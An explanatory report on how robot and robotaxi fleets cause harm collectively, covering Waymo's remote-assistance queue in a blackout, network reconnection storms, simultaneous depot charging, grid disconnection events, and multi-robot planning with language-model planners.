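A fleet's requests to its remote operators should be modelled as a queue with a limited number of customers, because a car waiting for an answer does not drive on and make another request. A call centre, by contrast, serves a public so large that the people on hold hardly reduce the number who might still call.

Let N be the number of cars in the area, c the number of assistants, and s the minutes they need per answer. A moving car makes r requests a minute, each of which stops it until the answer comes. If H cars are standing, either waiting or getting their answer, the other N − H make r(N − H) requests a minute. The assistants can give at most c/s answers a minute. When all of them are busy, H settles at the point where the two rates are equal:

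r(N − H) = c/s, so H = N − c/(s·r)

The table uses Waymo's 829 cars, which is too high because not all of them were in the area at once. The other values are assumptions. The 70 assistants are February's worldwide total, the request rates are illustrative, and one minute per answer is pessimistic, since Waymo says answers take a "matter of seconds".

| Requests per moving car | Assistants | Time per answer | Cars standing | Average stop |
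|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 a minute | 70 | 1 minute | 129 | 1.8 minutes |
| 0.15 a minute | 70 | 1 minute | 362 | 5.2 minutes |
| 0.15 a minute | 70 | 30 seconds | 58 | 30 seconds |
| 0.1 a minute | 35 | 1 minute | 479 | 13.7 minutes |

From the first row to the second, a 50% increase in requests nearly triples the number of standing cars. It also raises the average stop from just under 120 seconds, the point at which California starts counting, to well over it, so a modest change on the street would produce a very large jump in the statistics. In the third row, faster answers leave some assistants free, so there is no queue and the formula doesn't apply. The 58 cars are those getting an answer at any moment.

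In the second row, 829 moving cars would make 124 requests a minute, 54 more than the assistants can answer. The queue grows until 362 cars are stopped in the road waiting for help. The 467 cars still moving then make only as many requests as the assistants can answer, so the queue stops growing.

This also means that extra cars provide no more transport during an overload. At 0.15 requests a minute per car, 70 assistants can keep 467 cars moving while another 70 cars are getting answers, so the area can hold 537 cars without a queue. Each car beyond that only adds to the number standing still. An operator could park 292 of the 829 cars at the kerb without losing any transport.

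Koopman, the robotaxi-safety expert, made a similar argument. He told Fortune that the problems during the blackout looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault in the cars, and that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars had trouble. The model supports suspending service quickly, because with 0.15 requests a minute, the number of standing cars reaches about 90% of its final value within 15 minutes. Waymo suspended service about 55 minutes after the surge began.

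However, the model doesn't explain everything. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post published three days after the blackout, reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. Even if every crossing had needed an answer and all of them had happened between 4 and 6 p.m., operators would have received about 58 requests a minute, which 70 people could have handled at one minute per request. So either far fewer than 70 people were available for these requests, or answers took longer than a minute, or cars sent repeated requests or requests about other things. Waymo's published figures don't show which.

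### Answers that no car can use

As Smith noticed, the robotaxis that blocked one another that evening may also have wasted the assistants' time. If every car in a line at a dark junction asks for confirmation, only the front one can use the answer. By the time the second car reaches the junction, the traffic has changed and the car has to ask again.

If a third of all answers go to cars that cannot move, 70 assistants give only about 47 useful answers a minute. At 0.1 requests per car, the number of standing cars then rises from 129 to 362, the same as if the cars had made 50% more requests. It isn't public whether Waymo's cars ask for confirmation while they are behind another car. But this is one way poor management of requests could cause the delays Smith suspects, which spiral beyond what a staff shortage would explain. He also suggests that the assistants may have answered and the cars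 rejected the advice, which would take as much staff time as useful answers.

The order in which assistants answer requests can also affect who is harmed by the delay. A system that answers in order of arrival gives a car on a quiet side street the same priority as the one blocking Grant Avenue. In the second row of the table, each car waits a little over four minutes for an assistant. If the ten cars in the most harmful places went to the front of the line, everyone else would wait about nine seconds longer. The benefit is well worth that delay, but the system can't identify those ten cars from their requests alone. It would need the positions of the other stopped cars and the city's list of emergencies.

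Waymo told the hearing that it was creating a triage system to prioritise operational problems, according to SFCTA. Its representatives would not say when the company would have more staff.

The same arithmetic applies to indoor robots, though this is an analogy with robotaxis, not a recorded case. If one technician has to reset 20 delivery robots after a fire alarm and each reset takes three minutes, the last robot waits an hour. Resetting the robots nearest the exits first does not increase the total time.

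### Waymo's two fixes

Waymo has told the commission about two changes. An internal alert now warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, so they can react sooner. The company can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context so they send fewer requests.

In the model, marking the region lowers r. If r fell from 0.15 to 0.05, the queue would disappear, and only about 40 cars would be getting an answer at any moment. The alert should help staff lower N, but only if somebody acts on it quickly. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Cooper explained at the hearing that Waymo did not cancel trips at once because its protocol is to get riders to their destinations. That is reasonable for each rider, but it keeps the cars in the area. Recalled cars also have to cross dark junctions on the way to the depot, which may be one reason the city's reports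 peaked after the suspension. Waymo did tell its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back in waves.

Waymo introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution during its early deployment, and says they worked in smaller outages. If 100 cars each made 0.15 requests a minute, 70 assistants would receive 15 a minute, which they could easily handle. Growth in the fleet was enough to make the same per-car rule inadequate.

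Removing the check, though, also removes a safeguard that someone once thought worth having. Remote assistants can also be wrong. According to the senator's report, federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on wrong information from a remote assistant. Fewer requests at dark signals would probably make the city safer overall, but Waymo has published no figures comparing the cars' judgement at these junctions with the assistants'.

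Both fixes are also specific to traffic lights, and an earthquake, a flood or thick smoke would lead to other kinds of requests. An alert that counted all requests would cover those cases too. In Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), the head of George Mason University's autonomy and robotics centre objected to calling the blackout an edge case, arguing that California loses power all the time. Koopman wants Waymo to hold mock disaster drills with city officials. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood asked for a workforce that can expand in an emergency, and San Francisco wants the state to require emergency plans that grow with the fleet.

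Waymo would need about 108 assistants, 38 more than the assumed 70, to serve all 829 cars without a queue if each car made 0.15 requests a minute and each answer took one minute. The 38 in reserve would have to start work within minutes, and parking cars is quicker than bringing them in.

### A slow answer can be worse than none

Waymo's letter to the senator says that its cars can keep driving and find a suitable place to pull over if they lose contact with remote assistance. On 20 December, many cars still had contact but received answers late, and some stayed stopped at the junction. Those cars might have behaved better if they had lost contact completely, because they would not have been waiting for a reply.

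A time limit could close this gap. If no answer came within a minute, for example, the car would act as if the link were dead and look for a place at the kerb. Expired requests would also leave the queue. But if many cars sent requests at the same moment, they would time out together and compete for the same kerb space, so the limit should vary slightly from car to car.

The link may not have been good that evening. A Waymo spokesperson told Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell (2025), in *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?*, that the outage's effect on "local connectivity" had contributed to the delays. Waymo did not repeat this in its blog post or its answer to the commission, where it attributed the delays to the number of requests. Mobile masts often have batteries for a few hours, so some may have failed towards evening, just as requests rose, though this is a guess. A large share of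 the cars eventually drove on, which suggests that most could still reach an operator.

### Cruise in North Beach, August 2023

Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, had a clearer network problem, although not the one it first described. On a Friday night in August 2023, a day after California allowed it to expand its service, about ten of its cars stopped on narrow streets in North Beach, San Francisco. Cruise said that a large festival had caused "wireless bandwidth constraints" and delayed its connection to the cars, according to Fortune (2023). San Francisco Chronicle's *Cruise blames Outside Lands for driverless car traffic fiasco in San Francisco* (2023) reported that the police also blamed the crowd's phones.

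KTVU's *Outside Lands not to blame* (2023) reports that Cruise corrected its account a few days later. The company said a pedestrian had deliberately interfered with one car, which stopped and waited for a remote adviser. More pedestrians got in its way, and other Cruise cars queued behind it. The blockage took about 15 minutes to clear. Cruise said limited bandwidth had only slowed the advisers' guidance to several cars.

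The correction is more plausible than the original explanation. The festival was in Golden Gate Park, several miles from North Beach, and a mobile cell in a city usually covers a few streets, so phones in the park should not have added much traffic to the cells in North Beach. The network may have mattered more near the park, where several Cruise cars stalled in the crowds leaving the festival. The company said that data lag and the mass of pedestrians together forced its field teams to move some of the cars. The San Francisco Standard, as relayed by Fortune, reported that a police officer drove one car away but could not get control of the others, and that the street had to close.

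Supervisor Aaron Peskin replied that the first cause hardly mattered, because the remote assistants could not reach the cars in time to move them. He had a point. A person standing in front of one car causes a small obstruction, which becomes a jam when the cars queued behind it also depend on a slow network.

### Retries that keep an overload going

A network can fail in the same way as a pool of assistants. The problem is worse in a network because a computer that gets no reply usually resends its request, whereas a waiting car in the model sends only one.

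Suppose a power cut disconnects 800 robots from their fleet manager. When the power returns, they all try to reconnect in the same second, which engineers call a reconnection storm. The server can set up 20 connections a second and queues the rest. If the robots simply waited, all would be connected after 40 seconds.

But each robot gives up after 10 seconds and sends a new request. By then the server has connected 200 robots. The other 600 join the back of the line again, with their old requests still in it. The server spends the next 30 seconds answering those abandoned requests. When it reaches the second batch, those have expired too, and the robots have sent a third and a fourth. From then on the server works at full speed but connects no robots. Long after the power cut ends, the retries alone keep the server overloaded until somebody restarts it or tells the robots to stop retrying.

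A server can avoid this by refusing any request it cannot handle immediately. The refused robots then get a failure response at once, and old requests don't pile up. If these robots all retry at the same moment every second, the last one connects after 40 seconds, but the server has received 16,400 requests to connect 800 robots. Even refusing a request takes some work, and a weak server may collapse under that load.

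Randomised exponential back-off reduces the load. Each robot waits for a random time of up to 2 seconds after a first refusal, up to 4 seconds after a second, up to 8 after a third, and so on. The table is simplified in that each round finishes before the next begins.

| Round | Length | Robots trying | Robots connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 1 s | 800 | 20 |
| 1 | 2 s | 780 | 40 |
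| 2 | 4 s | 740 | 80 |
| 3 | 8 s | 660 | 160 |
| 4 | 16 s | 500 | 320 |
| 5 | 32 s | 180 | 180 |

The server now receives 3,660 requests instead of 16,400, and the last robot connects after about a minute. Doubling the wait lets the robots adapt to an overload of unknown size. The randomness is just as important, because if every robot waited exactly 2 seconds, then exactly 4, and so on, their requests would still arrive together and only 20 robots would connect each time. After ten attempts over 17 minutes, only 200 would be connected.

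Back-off does not give priority to the robots that most need to reconnect. A robot blocking a hospital corridor draws its waiting time from the same range as one in its charging bay. The fleet's software could give a shorter range to robots in places where they may cause harm, provided that each robot can determine its location and the potential for harm there without the network.

### Mobile networks that turn devices away

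A fleet operator can choose how its own server handles a surge of traffic, but on a public mobile network, where its robots share each cell with everyone's phones, the carrier makes that choice.

In a 4G cell, a device without a connection starts by sending a code picked at random, typically from 54. If two devices send the same code at the same moment, usually both fail. When 10 devices send at once, 8.5 succeed on average. With 54 devices, about 20 succeed, which is close to the maximum. With 300, only about one does, because nearly every code is picked by several devices. Devices can typically send these codes 200 times a second, so a few hundred robots would not overload a cell by themselves. Tens of thousands of phones and other devices reconnecting together after a blackout could, and any robots in the area would have to compete with them for a connection.

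The standards for mobile networks therefore include access barring. The cell broadcasts a probability, such as 10%, and each device draws a random number to see whether it may try. A device that loses the draw waits and draws again. In the crowded case, about 30 of the 300 devices would try, and 17 would succeed instead of one. Barring also causes delay. At 10%, a device loses nine draws on average before it may try, and the network can set the average wait after each lost draw from 4 seconds to about eight and a half minutes. Even the shortest setting adds 36 seconds on average, more than the "matter of seconds" in which a Waymo normally gets its answer.

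Emergency services and some utilities have special access classes that can bypass the random draw for network access. Ordinary subscriptions don't, so a robotaxi in front of a fire station would have the same chance of connecting as a phone trying to stream a video. Regulators could give robots a priority class, but other users would then wait longer, and a fleet of thousands would remove much of the advantage that ambulances have now.

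Network operators can also bar whole groups of devices from connecting. Later versions of 4G let them hold back devices that tolerate delay, such as electricity meters, and 5G sorts connection attempts into categories that an operator can restrict separately. If an operator placed all of a robotaxi company's cars in one such group, every car that had lost its link would stay offline until the restriction ended. The cars would then fall back on their safe stop together, which is one of the explanations for the stoppage in Wuhan.

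Smith wondered whether Waymo's cars can use several mobile networks, or a connection other than a mobile network. Two networks protect well against a fault in one, but less well against a blackout or a festival, because the masts of both may depend on the same substation and a festival crowd's phones will congest both.

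## Simultaneous charging and disconnection

The substation that feeds a mobile mast may also feed the depot where a robot fleet recharges. Each charger in the depot lowers the current when the battery gets hot or nearly full, and a breaker cuts the charger off if its cable carries too much current. These limits protect individual batteries and circuits, but not the feeder, which is the line that brings power to the site and often to its neighbours, or the transformer that supplies the feeder.

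Utilities build feeders for less than the combined maximum load of the devices connected to them, because people rarely switch everything on at once. They plan with a coincidence factor, the highest load that a group of devices draws at one time divided by the sum of their individual maximum loads. *Deadline-Aware Electric Vehicles Charging with Distribution Transformer Overload Mitigation* (2026) simulates a transformer rated at 100 kW that can carry 120 kW for short periods. The cars on it charge at up to 7 kW each, so 18 charging at full power overload it even if no house uses any power.

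### Five hundred empty cars

Suppose a depot has 500 robotaxis and a 50 kW charger for each, so the chargers could draw 25 MW together. With a coincidence factor of 0.3, the utility plans for 7.5 MW, or 150 cars charging at once.

On an ordinary day, 7.5 MW is plenty. *Dynamic Smart Charging Through Integrated Agent-based Simulation and Optimization Modeling* (Su and Kockelman, 2026) simulates shared driverless cars in Austin, Texas, that drive about 270 miles a day and use about 0.25 kWh per mile, or 67 kWh a day. Five hundred of them need 33.5 MWh a day, which 7.5 MW delivers in about four and a half hours. If each car had a 30% chance of charging at the busiest moment, independently of the others, more than 200 would practically never charge at once.

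Suppose a power cut closes the depot for an evening. (Waymo's facilities lost power in the San Francisco blackout.) The cars carry passengers until their batteries run low, then come back and wait. When the power returns, all 500 start charging in the same second. The coincidence factor jumps from 0.3 to 1 and the load reaches 25 MW, more than three times what the utility planned for, even though every charger is within its limits. A protective relay would probably disconnect the feeder, cutting power to the neighbours too. If the chargers restart automatically, the overload happens again when someone switches the feeder back on.

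The factor of 0.3 may be too low for a fleet even without a power cut, because fleet vehicles keep similar hours. *Analyzing Simultaneous Charging Factors of Electric Vehicles Using Monte Carlo Simulation* (Nguyen and Le, 2026) models the Vietnamese island city of Phu Quoc in 2030. In the peak hour, 6,212 of 12,010 electric taxis were charging, a factor of 0.52, and 2,317 of 2,323 buses, a factor of nearly 1. Nguyen and Le assumed the hourly probabilities behind these results and had no charging records to check them against. Their own "simultaneous charging factor" is instead the average share of vehicles charging over a day, but the printed values don't match that definition. An average of 3,118 taxis out of 12,010 gives 0.26, but they report 0.64.

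An operator can prevent the 25 MW load by installing only 150 chargers, but the other 350 cars then have to wait, perhaps in the street, with too little charge to go elsewhere. Cars that ran flat on 4 July 2026 blocked streets.

For indoor robots, the queue for chargers is usually the bigger problem. *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (2026) simulated small fleets that share chargers of 1 or 2 kW. The mean wait for a charger ranged from about 20 minutes, for two robots with small batteries, to 487 minutes, for six robots with batteries twice the size. The larger batteries didn't help, because the robots always charged to full, so each session took longer. Two 2 kW chargers cut the wait for fleets of four and six to between 3 and 21 minutes. Six robots charging at 2 kW draw 12 kW, a small load for a hospital, but 500 warehouse robots charging at the same rate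 would draw 1 MW.

### What a random delay can and cannot do

The simplest protection against a simultaneous start is to make each charger wait a random time before starting. The table spreads the 500 starts evenly over windows of different lengths, with an assumed charging time of one hour per car. That is in line with the figure *Stay, Reposition, or Recharge* (Afèche, Benjaafar and Zhao, 2026) gives for bringing a robotaxi back to 80% on a fast charger.

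| Window for random starts | Rise in load | Peak load | Last car finishes after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 MW at once | 25 MW | 1 h |
| 10 minutes | 2.5 MW a minute | 25 MW | 1 h 10 min |
| 30 minutes | 0.8 MW a minute | 25 MW | 1 h 30 min |
| 2 hours | 0.2 MW a minute | 12.5 MW | 3 h |
| 3 h 20 min | 0.125 MW a minute | 7.5 MW | 4 h 20 min |

The ten-minute window spreads out the rise in load, which gives power stations and voltage regulators time to respond. It doesn't lower the peak, because the first car is still charging when the last one starts. For the last 50 minutes of the first hour, the feeder carries the full 25 MW. The peak falls only when the window is longer than the charge, and then in proportion, so a window twice as long as the charge halves the peak.

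A delay long enough to protect the feeder also wastes capacity. With a window of 3 hours 20 minutes, the load is at 7.5 MW only in the middle, and random variation pushes it somewhat above that about half the time. A fleet manager that shared out 7.5 MW among the cars would finish all 500 in 3 hours 20 minutes, an hour sooner than with random delays, and never exceed the limit. A later section covers such power budgets.

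British law requires the short kind of delay. Under *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* (2021), a charger must by default wait for a random time of up to 600 seconds, drawn to the nearest second, whenever it would otherwise start charging a vehicle or raise or lower the rate. It must also be capable of delays of up to 1,800 seconds, and the maximum must be adjustable remotely. The owner can cancel the delay each time. It does not operate in three cases:

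- The owner or the user has overridden it.
- An equivalent random delay has already applied to the same change.
- The charger is providing "response DSR services", which means that it is changing its load quickly to help balance the grid.

The delay covers reductions because thousands of chargers that stop together also disturb the grid. It covers starts partly because *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* also provide for default charging hours and define peak hours as 8 to 11 a.m. and 4 to 10 p.m. on weekdays. A default that avoids the peak naturally begins at 10 p.m., so without the delay, all chargers with that default would start together.

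The regulations mainly cover chargers in homes and workplaces and exempt rapid ones, so the depot's 50 kW chargers would probably fall outside them. Even the maximum random delay of 1,800 seconds would leave the depot's peak at 25 MW.

### How much power do real fleets draw?

Nobody appears to have published the measured load of a robotaxi depot or warehouse fleet, though the operators must have the data, since their utilities bill them from meters. The closest public figures are supply capacities. In Axios' *What's next in robotaxis* (2026), Brett Hauser, who runs the depot supplier Voltera, says a robotaxi depot needs 4 to 12 MW. Voltera has built ten sites with 40 MW in total. The 7.5 MW in the example is within Hauser's range, but a capacity doesn't show how many cars charge at once.

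In Su and Kockelman's simulation, 15,000 cars need about 1,000 MWh a day, an average of 42 MW. They charge 35% of it between 10 a.m. and 2 p.m., when demand for rides is lower, and 19% between 10 p.m. and midnight. The load is therefore about 88 MW around midday and 95 MW late in the evening, more than twice the average. No cars charge before 6 a.m. because the model assumes that no staff are there overnight to plug them in, so the shift pattern alone concentrates the load.

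Su and Kockelman also let the fleet respond to electricity prices and the state of the grid. Depending on the tariff, 18% to 25% of the charging fell between 10 p.m. and midnight. At 25%, the fleet would draw about 125 MW during those hours. The price signal should shift charging to these hours, because the grid as a whole has spare power then. But the feeder to a depot may have no spare capacity, and a signal that every car follows can cause them to charge at the same time.

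On a smaller scale, Yuhas, Ahir and colleagues (2025), in *Managing Charging Induced Grid Stress and Battery Degradation in Electric Taxi Fleets*, simulated 50 taxis with twenty 50 kW chargers. When each taxi drove until its battery was down to 20% and then charged at full power, overlapping sessions pushed the load above 200 kW. A machine-learned schedule spread the sessions out in a typical week, but over five years both methods still left distinct peaks where vehicles charged together. The simulation used one-hour steps, so it could not show shorter peaks, and it did not include a power cut.

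Research on warehouse robots has mostly looked at problems other than simultaneous charging. *Job Scheduling with Battery Recharging Constraints* (2026) cites a review in which fewer than 4% of planning papers on mobile robots dealt explicitly with battery limits. The scheduler in *Fleet-Level Battery-Health-Aware Scheduling for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2026), tested with up to 12 robots and 4 chargers, penalises late tasks, waiting for a charger, and uneven use of the robots, but not the site's total electrical load. *Autonomous mobile robot operations logistics* (2026) describes a charging rule that lowers the target battery level from 75% at the start of a shift to 40% at the end. This keeps robots working, but a fleet following the rule would end the shift with low batteries and recharge at the same time.

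### When devices protect themselves by disconnecting

Large groups of devices can also cause problems by disconnecting from the grid at the same moment. There are no recorded cases with robots, but grid authorities have documented several with other equipment, and in each one the devices operated as configured.

The grid in continental Europe runs at 50 Hz. Its frequency rises when power stations supply more than customers use and falls when they supply less. Until 2011, German solar inverters, which convert the current from the panels for the grid, had to disconnect when the frequency reached 50.2 Hz. One roof disconnecting helps reduce the surplus, but many disconnecting at once could have turned a small surplus into a large shortage. According to BMWi's *Grid-related ancillary services*, a page from the German economics ministry, about 9 GW of solar power could have shut down abruptly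 on a sunny day, and the European grid's balancing reserve covered only 3 GW. Other small plants, with a capacity of 27 GW, would have disconnected if the frequency then fell to 49.5 Hz.

The correction took years. The *Study on the 50.2Hz Problem* (2011) by FNN, a German grid technology body, counted about 315,000 installations to retrofit, at a cost of €65 million to €175 million. Technicians had to visit most of them, because remote maintenance was often possible only for much larger systems. The government made the retrofit compulsory in July 2012. pv magazine's *Germany retrofits 200,000 PV installations to meet 50 Hz requirement* (2014) reported that 200,000 were done by August 2014. The Renewable Energies Agency attributed delays to the number of parties involved.

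FNN proposed that about 4 GW of inverters gradually reduce their output as the frequency rose. The rest would still switch off abruptly, but at different frequencies scattered across the inverter types, much as Britain's random delay scatters switching times. Clean Energy Wire reports that gradual reduction has been mandatory for solar inverters across Europe since 2018.

In California, many solar inverters disconnected because they measured the grid's frequency incorrectly. On 16 August 2016, the Blue Cut fire caused 15 short circuits on power lines east of Los Angeles. Protective equipment cleared each fault correctly within a fraction of a second, but the grid lost 1,178 MW of solar power after the most serious one. According to the *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017) from NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American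 grids, about 700 MW of the loss came from inverters that misread the distorted voltage as a frequency below 57 Hz. The real frequency never fell below 59.867 Hz. These inverters tripped after 10 milliseconds, less than one cycle at 60 Hz. About 450 MW more was lost because inverters paused their output when the voltage left its normal range.

The reliability standard allowed inverters to trip immediately at 57 Hz, and many manufacturers had read this as a requirement. NERC recommended that inverters wait briefly before tripping and that they resume output within five seconds after a pause. The grid operators found eleven such losses of generation between August 2016 and May 2017. WECC's *Inverter Based Resource Disturbances in the Western Interconnection* describes four more in 2024, one of which removed 1,046 MW.

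NERC's *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* describes the loss of about 1,500 MW of customer demand in Virginia on the evening of 10 July 2024. After a component failed on a 230 kV line, automatic switches tried to reconnect the line three times from each end. The attempts caused six voltage dips in 82 seconds, each shorter than a tenth of a second. Data centres switch to batteries during a dip to protect their computers. Many also count the dips, and after three in a minute they move to their own generators and stay there until staff reconnect them by hand. At the third dip, about 1,260 MW of demand left the grid for hours.

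Repeatedly reconnecting a power line to restore it and counting voltage dips to protect a data center are each reasonable, but together they removed as much demand from the grid as a city uses. The public noticed nothing because the frequency rose only to 60.047 Hz and operators brought the voltage down.

A similar event in the same area again removed about 1,500 MW on 17 February 2025. The largest so far was on 22 July 2026, when nearly 3,800 MW of data centres in Virginia disconnected after another correctly cleared fault, according to PJM, the region's grid operator. The fault itself caused a first wave of 2,970 MW to disconnect. That loss raised the voltage, which caused a second wave of 1,099 MW to disconnect. PJM doesn't explain why the waves add up to slightly more than the net loss. Six days before this event, the federal regulator had ordered NERC to write binding standards for such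 customers, but rules on staying connected through a brief disturbance are not due until 2027.

A depot's chargers could behave in the same way if they all had the same firmware. The cars would lose only a few minutes of charging. The greater risk is that all 500 chargers reconnect together after the same waiting time, putting the 25 MW step on a grid that has just recovered from a fault. NERC gives a similar warning about data centres and advises grid operators to agree with large customers how quickly they may reconnect.

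### Switching devices on purpose

An attacker who controlled many internet-connected devices could deliberately change their power demand all at once. In 2018, Saleh Soltan and colleagues at Princeton simulated this on a model of the Polish grid, which serves about 38 million people. They found that a sudden rise in demand of about 1% at the summer peak could start a cascade of line failures and cut off most customers. A year earlier, a team in Vienna had estimated that an attack on the much larger continental European grid would need millions of devices.

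Bing Huang, Alvaro Cardenas and Ross Baldick disputed the Princeton result in 2019. Their model of a large North American regional grid included the protections real grids have, such as automatic load shedding, which disconnects some customers to save the rest. In their simulations, an attack could black out some customers or split the grid, but it did not cause a general blackout. Their result is probably the better guide, because a model without those protections will exaggerate a cascade.

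None of these studies concerns robots, and present fleets are too small to have such an effect by themselves. If all of Waymo's nearly 4,000 cars charged at 50 kW at once, they would draw nearly 200 MW, spread over many cities. Matching the 3 GW that Europe held in reserve in the German case would take 60,000 cars charging at that rate on one grid. For now, a robot fleet's charging endangers its own feeder and the neighbours on it.

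However, the companies that make chargers for robots also make them for ordinary cars. Germany's office for information security has warned that the country's power supply could be open to Chinese interference because so many of its inverters come from China, Clean Energy Wire reports. A manufacturer that can update every charger it has sold may control far more electric power than any robot operator.

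## Many robots rearranging one space

Robots that rearrange a shared space can cause harm by composition, one of the four routes to joint harm. Each robot moves an object it is allowed to move, at a permitted speed and force, to a place where one such object is harmless. Together the objects block a door, overload a floor or shelf, cover a sprinkler or cut off a room. Every robot may be back at its charger by then, so a monitor that tracks only the robots' positions and speeds would miss the hazard. Stopping the robots would not remove it either, because the pallets overloading a floor, for example, would stay where they are. An operator can end a power overload, by contrast, in seconds by switching off the chargers.

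### Ten pallets on an office floor

Suppose a company uses a former office as a storeroom. One bay of the floor measures 6 m by 4 m and is designed to carry 2.5 kN per square metre (the weight of about 255 kg), or 60 kN in total. Ten robots each bring an 800 kg pallet, which weighs 7.85 kN. Before setting it down, each robot divides its own load by the area of the bay and gets 0.33 kN per square metre, far below the limit. Together, the ten pallets weigh 78.5 kN, which is more than the bay is designed to carry.

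| Pallets on the floor | Total load | Load per square metre | Share of the design load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.9 kN | 0.33 kN | 13% |
| 7 | 54.9 kN | 2.29 kN | 92% |
| 8 | 62.8 kN | 2.62 kN | 105% |
| 10 | 78.5 kN | 3.27 kN | 131% |
| 12 | 94.2 kN | 3.92 kN | 157% |
| 14 | 109.9 kN | 4.58 kN | 183% |

The eighth pallet puts the floor over its load limit, although the robot that brings it does exactly what the first one did. Even ten pallets wouldn't make the floor look full, since at 1.2 m by 0.8 m each they would cover only 9.6 of its 24 square metres. Structural engineers commonly design for about one and a half times the stated load, so ten pallets probably wouldn't collapse the floor. But they would use up about 60% of a safety margin meant for weak concrete and wrong estimates, and twelve would use up all of it.

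A robot's sensors can weigh the pallet it is lifting but not the pallets already on the floor. Sending it the current total doesn't solve the problem. Suppose six pallets are on the floor and the last four robots request the total at the same moment. Each receives 47 kN, adds its own 8 kN, and goes ahead because 55 kN is below the 60 kN limit, but the four pallets together push the load over it. A reliable check has to count pallets that are still on their way.

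A per-robot limit of 2.5 kN per square metre of pallet footprint would keep even a completely covered floor within its design load, provided that nobody stacks pallets. But it would cut the maximum pallet weight from 800 kg to 245 kg, and ten pallets of that weight would use only 40% of the bay's capacity.

In other cases, the last robot to add an object may or may not be able to detect the hazard. Sprinklers need free space below them to spread their water, and the American code NFPA 13 generally requires about 46 cm. If six robots each add a 50 cm box to a stack under a sprinkler at 3 m, the fifth box leaves enough room but the sixth touches the sprinkler. The sixth robot could measure the gap with a camera, so a rule in its own safety envelope would help. The hazard is harder to detect in a room with two doors. One robot leaves bed frames at the east door because its map shows the west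 door open, while another leaves them at the west door because its map shows the east door open. Neither robot can see both doors, and together they trap anyone inside.

### Building by reacting to what others left behind

Robots can rearrange a space together without a common plan. Termites build mounds by responding to changes other termites have made to the mound, a form of indirect coordination that biologists call stigmergy. In *Designing Collective Behavior in a Termite-Inspired Robot Construction Team*, Werfel, Petersen and Nagpal (2014) gave robots a version of this and proved that it can produce a structure specified in advance.

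The user specifies a structure made of square bricks. Before work begins, a program turns the design into a ground plan with the final height of each stack and a direction of travel between neighbouring stacks. Every robot carries this same plan. The Wyss Institute's *Robotic construction crew needs no foreman* explains that no robot knows who else is working. A robot collects a brick, climbs onto the structure and follows the arrows. It adds the brick to a stack only if three checks succeed:

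- The stack is still below its final height.
- Every stack just before it on the path is already higher, or finished.
- Every stack just after it is exactly as high, unless the design makes that step too steep to cross.

The checks matter because the robots can climb only one brick at a time and cannot push a brick into a gap between two others. Even where the design calls for a brick, placing it too early can create a cliff that no robot can climb or a gap that none can fill. Each such brick would be correct by itself, as each pallet was. The third check prevents cliffs ahead of the robot, since adding a brick to one of two level stacks makes a step only one brick high. Werfel and colleagues showed that any number of robots following these rules will finish the structure without getting stuck.

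The physical demonstration was on a much smaller scale than the proof. Three climbing robots with onboard sensors built structures from foam blocks, including a staircase four blocks high, according to National Geographic's *Inspired by Swarming Termites, Robots Can Build Without Supervision*.

The robots' rules are local, but the program that generated them used the whole design. For some structures it finds no workable set of directions, and in the worst case its search time grows exponentially with the number of stacks. A robot can also infer the state of distant stacks from neighbouring ones only because all the robots follow the same rules. Robots that put away deliveries usually have no final design. If each one put its pallet at the end of an existing row to keep the stock together, ten pallets placed end to end would make a wall 12 m long, enough to divide a hall of that width. This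 scenario is conjecture, but it requires only that placement rule and the lack of an overall plan for the hall.

In *Self-organizing robots* (2014), a Harvard press release, Nagpal suggests that people may eventually want something between central and decentralised control. The release also explains that the failure of a central controller could stop the whole system.

### One planner, several robots

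When one planner divides a task among several robots, each robot receives only its own part, so the planner has to check the combined effect of all the parts. Many research systems now use a language model as the planner, which turns a request such as "clear the storeroom" into a list of actions for each robot.

Language models make dangerous plans even for a single robot. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on household and other tasks with a hidden danger, using a program to check each plan against fixed rules. The best planner failed to produce a workable plan on only 0.4% of the tasks, but its plans were dangerous on about 28%. In the paper's main example, a robot has to put down a knife, and leaving it on the table is safe unless a child is nearby. In a team, another robot can change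 that condition. If one robot leaves the knife on an empty table and a second brings a child's chair to it, together they create a danger, although neither action is dangerous by itself.

*Logic-Based Verification of Task Allocation for LLM-Enabled Multi-Agent Manufacturing Systems* (Lim, Tavakkoli Anbarani and colleagues, 2026) tested joint plans directly. OpenAI's GPT-5 planned how two to four robots should assemble parts at a shared station, given written safety rules about the order of steps and which steps must never overlap. In a second condition, a checking program searched every state the plan could reach and returned any violation to the model, which had up to five attempts to repair the plan. Each scenario had 20 trials.

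| Robots | Safety rules | Rules kept, planner alone | Rules kept, with the checker | Average checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 50% | 92.5% | 0.1 s |
| 3 | 3 | 76% | 92% | 1.5 s |
| 4 | 4 | 50% | 86% | 25 s |

The model had all the rules in its instructions and still broke half of them in two of the three scenarios. The percentages count rules, but breaking even one rule makes a plan unsafe. With four robots and the checker, 11 of 80 rule checks still failed, so between 3 and 11 of the 20 plans remained unsafe. The checker at least identified them, so a factory could refuse to run them. Scaling the checker is a bigger problem. Going from two robots to four multiplied the number of states it had to search by 86, and Lim and colleagues expect that larger plants will need to divide the checking among subsystems.

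A checker can also check only the rules that someone has written down. The rules in this experiment covered order and overlap, but none tracked a running total. Nguyen and colleagues list four things that coordination between robots must provide: exclusion keeps two robots from claiming the same task, tool or space; precedence makes a step wait for the one before it; synchronisation aligns actions that must happen together; and agreement keeps everyone on the same version of the plan. The ten robots in the storeroom could satisfy all four and still overload the floor.

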